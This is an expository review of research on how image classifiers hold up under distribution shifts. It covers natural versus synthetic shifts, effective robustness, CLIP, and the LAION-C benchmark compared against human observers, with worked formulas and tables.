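A model's sketch score is also weak evidence of how well it will handle camera images taken in fog. A drawing has sharp, dark lines and no natural texture, while fog weakens both outlines and texture, so a model that has learned to read crisp lines won't necessarily find faint ones. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models and found that CLIP was more robust mainly on natural shifts, a group that includes ImageNet-Sketch, and generally no more robust on the other kinds of change in the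 study.

*DINOv3* gives newer results, including both scores for nine models. Models with higher accuracy on drawings tended to have lower error on ImageNet-C (a correlation of about −0.8, or −0.6 without the weakest model), probably because stronger models do better at most things. But the connection is loose enough that SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 were only half a point apart on drawings, although DINOv3 did far better on ImageNet-C. Someone choosing between those two for an outdoor camera would learn almost nothing from their scores on drawings, and would do better to test both on pictures taken in fog where the camera will hang.

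## The comparison of 204 models on natural shifts

Most of the tests so far use a program to alter ImageNet's photographs. A customer's pictures differ from ImageNet's in other ways, because they show different objects and rooms from different angles. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether success on programmed changes predicts success on unaltered photographs from new sources. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which took about a billion predictions.

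In the comparison of 204 models, most methods that made models more robust to noise, blur or deliberate attacks gave little or no benefit on new photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of pictures, but this helped only a little.

### Photographs from new sources

The study calls a shift natural if the test pictures are unmodified, and synthetic if someone altered existing pictures to make the test. Its natural shifts come from five collections.

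ImageNetV2 has 10,000 photographs, ten for each ImageNet category. Its makers repeated ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. People label the old and new pictures about equally well, but ordinary ImageNet models are about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new ones.

ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs by paid workers, who placed objects in prescribed poses against prescribed backgrounds. It shares 113 categories with ImageNet.

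ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames. Taori and colleagues first tested models on single frames from each dataset, treating them as photographs from a new source. They then added up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to people, and counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled every frame correctly.

ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 mislabelled, which makes its scores hard to interpret. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 do little better than guessing on it. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, so fast progress there partly reflects how its makers chose the photographs.

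### Effective robustness

As on ImageNet-C, more accurate models usually do better on new photographs too. Taori and colleagues therefore first worked out how well an ordinary model with a given clean accuracy does on the shifted pictures. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to standard models, which had trained only on ImageNet and without any method meant to make them robust. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its measured accuracy minus the curve's prediction:

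$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

The curve is a straight line after a logit transformation of both accuracies:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+b,$$

where $x$ is clean accuracy and the standard models determine $a$ and $b$. The fraction $x/(1-x)$ is the odds of a right answer. Take an invented shift with $a=1$ and $b=-\ln 2$, which halves the odds. A model with 75% clean accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, which become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. In general, $\beta(x)=x/(2-x)$.

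The transformation matters most for accurate models. On this invented shift, standard models with clean accuracies of 50%, 75% and 90% score 33.3%, 60% and 81.8%. A straight line through the first two raw results would predict 76% for the third model, which would then appear to have almost six points of extra robustness even though it is a standard model.

Effective robustness alone doesn't make a method useful, so the study also reports relative robustness, which is how much the method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted data. The table shows both measures for four invented models.

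| Invented model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Curve's prediction | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | – |
| Larger network | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | +6.7 |
| Trained against attacks | 60% | 50% | 42.9% | +7.1 | −10 |
| Trained on more varied pictures | 80% | 72% | 66.7% | +5.3 | +12 |

The network trained against attacks has the highest effective robustness but the lowest accuracy on shifted data, so a buyer should prefer either of the other two new models.

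Damaging a model can even raise its effective robustness. If the starting model guesses at random on half of the pictures, its clean accuracy falls to about 37.5% and its shifted accuracy to about 30%. The curve predicts a shifted accuracy of 23%, so the damaged model's effective robustness is +7 percentage points. Effective robustness is therefore best for comparing models with similar clean accuracy.

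### Which methods helped

Clean accuracy alone predicted the standard models' results on ImageNetV2 with an $r^2$ that rounds to 1.00, and their results on ObjectNet with an $r^2$ of 0.95.

Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, those clearly above the ImageNetV2 curve had mostly trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories was 2.1 points above the curve, several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it, and EfficientNet-L2, which used 300 million pictures from an internal Google collection, was 1.1 points above it. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

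More training data did not by itself make a model more robust. A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second of it, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the curve.

Networks trained against attacks had the same weakness as the third invented model. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on groups of neighbouring frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

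The next table shows how well effective robustness to synthetic changes predicted effective robustness to natural ones among the non-standard models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no prediction.

| Natural test | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
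| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The study concludes that robustness to synthetic shifts is at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. This fits the results on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but is too strong for video, perhaps because video frames often have compression damage and blur. For instance, training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on single frames from YTBB-Robust by 6.3 points.

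A correlation also doesn't show that training on a corruption will help on natural shifts. A network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation lost 1% under that change, compared with 12% for an ordinary network. On neighbouring video frames, it lost 18%, compared with 19% for the ordinary network.

### DeepAugment and ImageNet-R

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) argued against an early version of this study. They introduced DeepAugment, which sends each training photograph through a network built to compress or sharpen images. It randomly damages that network during the pass, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with unusual distortions. The classifier trains on both the distorted copies and the originals.

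They tested it on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and embroideries. The table compares error rates on these images with error rates on ImageNet's photographs of the same categories.

| Network | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretrained on ten times more labelled photographs | 7.0% | 62.8% |
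| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| With both | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8% | 58.7% |

Augmentation thus helped on images that had not been digitally altered, and it helped much more than the additional photographs did. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs with real blur. Every kind of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these.

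Augmentation helped little on the other two tests. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on North American shopfronts and 56.7% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On photographs of clothing with a changed viewpoint, zoom, size or degree of obstruction, no method improved results much more than its better score on ordinary test pictures would explain.

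Taori and colleagues added DeepAugment and ImageNet-R to their comparison and largely confirmed the result. ResNet-50 with both augmentations had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The choice of measure hardly matters here, since the plain reduction in error on ImageNet-R was 10.7 points and the error on ordinary photographs barely changed. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the choice of test pictures. Renditions and blur change an object's surface appearance, as augmentation does, but a French pharmacy may have a different kind of shopfront.

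ImageNetV2 may also be a less demanding test of robustness than it first appeared. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found a statistical bias in how the dataset's makers selected pictures. Correcting for that bias reduces the accuracy loss to 3.6 points.

The two groups still weigh extra training data differently. Instagram pretraining cut a large ResNeXt's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Taori and colleagues count gains like this in favour of more data. Hendrycks and colleagues discount this one because people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, so ImageNet-R may not be a shift for that network. Their caution looks justified, given how much CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed such pictures from its training data.

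### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, thought the problem might be the choice of corruptions. For example, ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotation.

They measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps, meaning how far training on one protects a network against the other. A clustering program then sorted the corruptions into six groups. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained damage and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. From these groups they drew thousands of small test sets at random. For each set, they compared the accuracy losses of 21 models with the same models' losses on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

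Corruption sets correlated better with the natural tests when they covered more groups. Sets of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.67, while sets with one corruption from each group had 0.72. Sets with three corruptions from each group had 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the better of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. The improvement is modest, and both older tests predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the new sets did.

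Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of at least 0.86 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, whereas Taori and colleagues found 0.25 for corruptions in general. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two papers measure robustness. Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss in accuracy (clean minus shifted) because industry usually judges robustness that way. On many tests, more accurate models lose less. In the invented example above, the loss falls from 16.7 points at 50% clean accuracy to 8.2 points at 90%. Losses on two tests can therefore correlate strongly even if no model has any effective robustness.

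Laugros and colleagues say that their models have comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from ResNet-18, at about 70%, to much larger networks pretrained on web images. They also used fewer models, so the measure may not explain everything. The plain correlation is reasonable for a company choosing among finished models, which doesn't need to know why one does better, but a researcher who wants to know whether a training method adds robustness needs the comparison that controls for accuracy.

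### Accuracy on the line

The close fit between clean and shifted accuracy also holds on datasets other than ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. They transformed the accuracies with the probit, which has much the same effect as the logit. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.997 on a replication of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 on satellite pictures from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training pictures only moved it along the fitted line.

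They offer a simple model of why this happens. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The images of each class are points scattered with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction around a centre $y\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has the accuracy

$$\text{acc}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Now let the shift change $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction and $\beta$ is now just a number. The new accuracy is

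$$\text{acc}'=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta^{\top}\mu+\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to $\theta$, so the term with $\Delta$ nearly vanishes. This leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}')\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}),$$

a straight line on the probit scale. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 95% to about 88%.

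The derivation also suggests that a model can rise above the line if its training data contain information about $\Delta$. That would fit the results for DeepAugment, whose distortions may resemble the change from photographs to renditions but not the change from ImageNet to ObjectNet.

The linear relationship also fails when a shift changes how pixels vary together. Independent noise on every pixel does this, because the pixels of natural images are correlated. On CIFAR-10, the linear fit under such noise was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance structure as the images.

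A more worrying exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals used to test whether models can detect tumours. Among models trained from scratch that were 95% accurate on images from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Strong augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it. A hospital therefore can't rely on even good test results from elsewhere.

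Clean and shifted accuracy can even move in opposite directions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can cause this, and proves a lower bound on the shifted error for linear classifiers.

### Why CLIP is above the line

CLIP loses about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, half as much as ordinary ImageNet models do. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five possible causes of this smaller loss: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the label phrases used in testing, and the training objective that matches each image to its caption.

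Earlier results had already ruled out the amount of training data alone as the explanation, since training on a random subset leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues tested the effect of captions using the original Flickr text of 463,622 ImageNet photographs and found no benefit. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

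They then tried to obtain CLIP's robustness without a language model, using nearly 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. Searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories gave usable labels for 11% of the pictures. After further training on these labelled pictures, the network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line for ImageNet-trained models.

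Changing the label phrases sometimes seemed to add effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as random guessing would. Several training objectives similar to CLIP's added little or nothing when the pictures came from ImageNet. The main cause is therefore the kind of pictures used in training, though the experiments don't show which pictures matter. The networks were also far less accurate than current ones.

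*CLIMP* (2026) argues that network design can matter more than the amount of data. It replaces CLIP's transformers with Mamba, a design that processes a picture as a sequence, and averages two points higher than the best comparable transformer across five ImageNet variants. It also beats a CLIP model trained on 167 times more data on one of them, ImageNet-O. However, ImageNet-O consists of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so it doesn't test tolerance of changed images. The result also doesn't contradict Fang and colleagues, who attribute robustness to the kind of data, not its quantity.

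Newer studies still use these test sets for models trained on web-scale data. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared CLIP with a version designed for robustness and with SigLIP 2, on ImageNet-A and other sets of difficult natural pictures. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every case. The version of CLIP designed for robustness scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, less than ordinary CLIP. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports that its test-time adaptation method beat the best earlier one by 0.7 to 1.7 points on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Both studies compare plain accuracy, so they don't show whether the newer models are further above the line than CLIP was.

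Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for such models. The line comes from networks trained on ImageNet, which do unusually well on ImageNet's own test pictures. CLIP is not specialised in this way, so it has no such advantage to lose on other pictures. Miller and colleagues similarly found that ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without further training lost less accuracy on the replication of CIFAR-10 than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did. Fang and colleagues also cite evidence that effective robustness falls almost steadily as developers fine-tune a model. A company that adapts CLIP to its own photographs should therefore repeat its robustness tests afterwards.

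### Generated shifts of continuous strength

Natural photographs rarely show the same scene in light, moderate and heavy snow. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make such series. For each of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 shifts, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. The weights used to make a picture are

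$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where $\theta$ are the original weights, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ the adjustments and $s$ the strength of the shift. Raising $s$ adds more snow while the scene stays roughly the same. Six shifts are weather or airborne particles, including fog, dust and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons and tattoos. The published set has about 192,000 pictures.

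A generator sometimes turns the object into something else at high strength, so the researchers filtered the results. A filter based only on CLIP removed 90% of the wrong pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard to recognise, so removing them made classifiers look better than they were. The researchers' own filter removed 88% of the wrong pictures and 12% of the good ones.

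The series can be used to find a failure point, the lowest strength at which a model mislabels a given picture. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, but many came suddenly with the cartoon style at a strength of 1.5, perhaps because models began to label the pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. A standard vision transformer was among the best models on paintings at low strength and among the worst at high strength, which a single average would hide.

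Training methods strongly affected robustness. The overall score is calculated like ImageNet-C's relative mCE, but with AlexNet at 1 instead of 100. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.93. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which is roughly ten times larger, improved the score to 0.72, while pretraining on ImageNet's own images without labels improved it to 0.64. More data is therefore not the only way to gain robustness to these shifts, although this score, unlike effective robustness, does not control for clean accuracy.

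The generated pictures are not fully realistic. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real photographs of the same kinds of object. A ResNet-50 stayed at about 95% accuracy up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined, most in fog, but it did worse on the real photographs throughout. They suggest that the real photographs also differed in quality, size and noise. Isolating the weather helps to find a cause, but all of these problems occur together in outdoor use. Like the severities in ImageNet-C, the strength $s$ has no physical unit.

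### Photographs taken by blind people

Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, tested models on photographs that blind people had taken with their phones and sent to helpers to learn what was in front of them. The test set, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 of these photographs in 200 ImageNet categories. Many show several objects, so the researchers accept any correct label.

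Across the 100 models tested, average accuracy was about 36 points lower than on ImageNet. Poor picture quality explains only part of this gap, since it was still about 32 points for photographs that annotators had marked as free of flaws. Some of it may come from a difference in categories, because the ImageNet scores appear to cover all 1,000. The table shows how much lower accuracy was for photographs with each flaw than for unflawed ones.

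| Flaw | Photographs | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Too dark | 287 | 5.3 |
| Blurred | 2,528 | 6.0 |
| Badly framed | 3,755 | 7.5 |
| Too bright | 320 | 11.1 |
| Rotated | 1,112 | 14.6 |
| Obscured | 169 | 17.5 |

Many photographs have more than one flaw, so the losses can't be attributed to single flaws. The losses may also be too low, because about 2,000 photographs count as both flawed and unflawed. A photograph counts as flawed if two of five annotators reported a flaw, and as unflawed if two reported none.

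The results agree with those of Taori and colleagues on photographs from real use. Relative to the trend from ImageNet to the new photographs, models with extra training data had an average effective robustness of 3.7 points, compared with 0.1 for models with special robustness methods. Between unflawed and flawed photographs, however, extra data gave only 0.1 points. Varied training pictures apparently helped with unfamiliar scenes but not with flawed photographs.

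Across the models, each additional point on ImageNet-C went with only about 0.56 points on the flawed photographs. The best model, VOLO, had no extra training data and labelled 87.0% of ImageNet's pictures correctly, but only 57.2% of the photographs taken by blind people. Rotation and bad framing together affect far more of these photographs than darkness or overexposure. ImageNet-C includes neither rotation nor bad framing, so the developer of an app for blind users would need to test for both separately.

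## LAION-C, the test built for models trained on web images

Li and colleagues argue that blur, noise and compression are already common in web images, so a model trained on those images may score well on ImageNet-C because it has seen these kinds of damage before, rather than because it can handle new ones. For such models, this is a more basic problem than the conditions ImageNet-C leaves out.

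Li and colleagues built LAION-C, named after the LAION collections, from distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. They found that the best models now match or beat people on most of these images. The distortions are probably less familiar to the models than ImageNet-C's, but it is much less certain that a high score predicts good performance under unexpected conditions in real use.

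### Six artificial distortions

The pictures come from ImageNet's test photographs. People can't choose among 1,000 categories in an experiment, so Li and colleagues grouped 285 of them into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat, chair and tool. They removed pictures that fit two classes and kept 273 per class. Six distortions at five intensities give each photograph 30 versions, for a total of 131,040 pictures.

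| Distortion | What the program does | Intensity 1 | Intensity 5 | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small photograph of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles | Edges and texture |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions | Overall layout |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short strokes in the local average colour | 224 columns | 60 columns | Contours and fine detail |
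| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with circles, squares and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes | View of the object, colours |
| Stickers | Pastes in 16-pixel squares from other photographs | 100 squares | 1,200 squares | View of the object, with misleading detail added |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells in a 14 × 14 grid, in a checkerboard pattern | By 50 levels | By 150 to 255 levels | Local brightness |

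The published description of Mosaic refers to its numbers as both tiles per side and tile sizes. Accuracy falls as the numbers rise, which fits only tile size.

Li and colleagues wanted accuracy to fall gradually from nearly perfect to chance. They set the highest intensities so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than guessing, which gives about 6% with 16 classes.

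Of the 58 vision models tested on LAION-C, the best, a very large transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% accuracy across all distortions and intensities. A modern ResNet-50 averaged only 19.9%, although it correctly labels 81.2% of ordinary ImageNet pictures when choosing among all 1,000 categories.

### How unfamiliar the distortions are

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web training data than ImageNet-C is. For the simplest, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related ideas, and easily found similar pictures. This supports their criticism of ImageNet-C, but they don't describe a comparable search for mosaics or glitch art. Both exist online, and their glitch effect draws on a public program for making such pictures.

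Li and colleagues next cite LAION-C's difficulty as evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to the models. The models' scores level off on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but vary widely on LAION-C. However, a picture with a familiar distortion can still be hard to classify if little information is left in it. Unadapted CLIP, for example, does poorly at ImageNet-C's highest severity. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that current models found challenging and set the top intensities to bring scores near chance, so the low scores were partly a result of the test's design.

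The LAION-C paper also reports that its test separates models better than other tests do. For nine models pretrained on LAION's two-billion-image collection, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of 10 on other test sets. However, the four such models in the main results table have overall scores from 36.4% to 57.3%, a standard deviation of only about 10 points. The 27-point figure probably includes differences between distortion intensities as well as between models.

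The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure that researchers developed to judge how closely computer-generated pictures resemble real ones. A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, called features. The FID then compares the averages and the spread of those features in the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

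where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average feature lists, $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the covariance matrices, which record how the features vary and vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in one set, and 5 and 3 in the other, the FID is $3^2+2^2=13$. Identical means and spreads give zero.

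Using CLIP features, Li and colleagues measured an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Part of each distance must come from what the images show, because LAION contains advertisements, diagrams and much else that ImageNet lacks. An FID between LAION and the undistorted photographs would show how much the distortions add, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

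The FID also compares whole sets, so a few pictures barely affect it, but Mintun and colleagues found that a few similar training pictures can be enough for a model to learn from. In a collection of 400 million pictures, one mosaic in every thousand would hardly change the FID but would give a model 400,000 mosaics to learn from.

The three arguments make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to these models than ImageNet-C, but they don't show that it is unfamiliar. A stronger test would be to remove any similar pictures from the training data and retrain, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.

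### Whether the pictures can be recognised at all

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had removed all information about what a picture shows. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, pretrained on LAION, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
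| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Most of the pictures therefore still contain usable information, though it may not be about the object. Li and colleagues say the fine-tuned model probably uses features that people would not, and they ask developers not to train on the set except for analysis.

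The averages also don't show that some pictures are nearly impossible to label. At the highest intensity, the fine-tuned model correctly labelled 47.7% of Mosaic pictures but only 14.3% of Stickers pictures. The 1,200 stickers have a combined area about six times that of the picture, and Li and colleagues estimate that they cover 92% of the object. The Stickers figures are approximate because the published results for the five intensities average 61.0% after fine-tuning, not the 67.4% in the table.

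Li and colleagues treat the fine-tuned scores as a ceiling for models that have not trained on the distortions. However, a smaller transformer built on OpenAI's CLIP scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard without such training, slightly more than the fine-tuned model.

### People and models compared

Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in the human experiment. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds in a darkened cabin, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The viewing time was much longer than in the cue-conflict experiment.

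| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% |

The best models far outperformed people when something covered the object or changed its brightness. People did better on Mosaic and on the strongest Vertical Lines, and they scored half a point higher on Glitched pictures overall.

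The best person's 4.4-point lead on Mosaic could be luck, because each person's score on a distortion rests on 300 pictures and has a margin of error of nearly six points. The model's 35-point lead on Luminance Checkerboard is too large to be luck. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so about six people saw each one, and the best-person column combines different people.

The comparison also favours the models because most of them had trained on ImageNet photographs of the same categories, taken from the same collection as the test pictures, and the students had not. The models may not have recognised the objects themselves. At high intensities of Stickers, almost nothing of the object remains visible, and Li and colleagues think the successful models probably use small pieces of background. Relying on background may let a model label a boat correctly from a patch of water, but it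 would be dangerous in a system looking for a swimmer.

GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, about the same as the best people, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%. Both made mistakes that few people would make. For example, GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

### Error consistency

A model can be as accurate as a person and still fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far two observers' mistakes overlap. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the formula as

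$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},\qquad p_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if observers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ made mistakes independently. A value of 1 means that they fail on the same pictures, and 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

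Suppose a person and a model are each right 60% of the time. They would agree on 52% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 71%, $\kappa$ is about 0.4. Klein and colleagues show that, when accuracies are equal, this is the overlap you would get if one observer copied 40% of the other's answers and answered the rest independently.

Li and colleagues report values from 0 to 0.4 for comparisons between people and models, though one of their figure captions gives 0.15 to 0.45. Older models had similar values on other distorted pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

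The conclusion is plausible, but low $\kappa$ values don't prove it, because unequal accuracies limit how high $\kappa$ can go. On Luminance Checkerboard, the largest EVA model was right 97.2% of the time and the average person 53.1%. Even if the model failed only on pictures that people also missed, $\kappa$ would be just 0.06.

Mixing easy and hard pictures has the opposite effect. If two observers are each right on 90% of mildly distorted pictures and 20% of heavily distorted ones, and their mistakes are unrelated within each group, their overall $\kappa$ is about 0.5 when the groups are the same size. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of human answers. If that list mixed all the intensities, the overlap they found could come entirely from models and humans both doing worse on the harder pictures.

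Li and colleagues also have no value for how well people agree with each other, since only one person saw each picture. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, provide that comparison for an earlier collection of distorted pictures, in which four people saw each of 65 conditions. They first placed the conditions on a common scale of difficulty for people:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_{\text{distorted}}-\bar l_{\text{undistorted}}}{s_{\text{undistorted}}},$$

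where $\bar l$ is people's average accuracy after a logit transformation and $s$ is its standard deviation on undistorted pictures. A strong blur and a weak noise with the same $\Delta$ are equally hard for people, whatever their settings. ImageNet-C's severities lack such a common meaning.

In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues left the most extreme conditions out of their comparison with models, because we can't learn how people or models recognise objects from conditions where both fail. People would probably also do no better than guessing at some of LAION-C's highest intensities. In the conditions that Xu and colleagues kept, people's mistakes overlapped more with other people's than with almost any model's. CLIP and BLIP, both trained with captions, were the most consistently similar to people.

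Klein and colleagues re-examined the same earlier collection and confirmed that people agree more with each other than with models. But most differences between individual models were too small to trust, because with 400 pictures the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ is about 0.2 wide. Li and colleagues' 11,400 human answers should make an overall value fairly precise, but there are only about 380 for each distortion at each intensity, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

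### Pictures that no camera takes

Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C matters because it stands in for unforeseen challenges, even though no phone or car camera turns a dog into a mosaic of other photographs. A model in use will receive some pictures unlike any in its training data. When those data already include every common kind of damage, only strange pictures can test how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

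The reply is right about what such a test needs, but it depends on the idea that a model that handles six strange distortions will handle a seventh. LAION-C's own results give some reason to doubt that. The larger of two BEiT transformers, trained by predicting hidden parts of pictures, scored 43.8% on Stickers, which covers the object with pasted squares. That was well above the best person. It scored only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, which covers the object with pasted shapes, and even the ResNet-50 did better. Success with pasted squares may therefore not carry over to mud on a lens.

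LAION-C and ImageNet-C also produce broadly similar model rankings. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. For the other 17%, a buyer would need results on real pictures to know which ranking to trust.

Artificial distortions can still help decide which real pictures to test. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ran 44 classifiers on digitally corrupted pictures and on photographs of the same pictures shown on a screen or printed. They ranked the pictures by how little probability a classifier gave to the right label under digital corruption. The riskiest 20% included 67% of the failures on mildly altered screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. When they ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence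 on the clean versions instead, the riskiest 20% included 58% and 36%.

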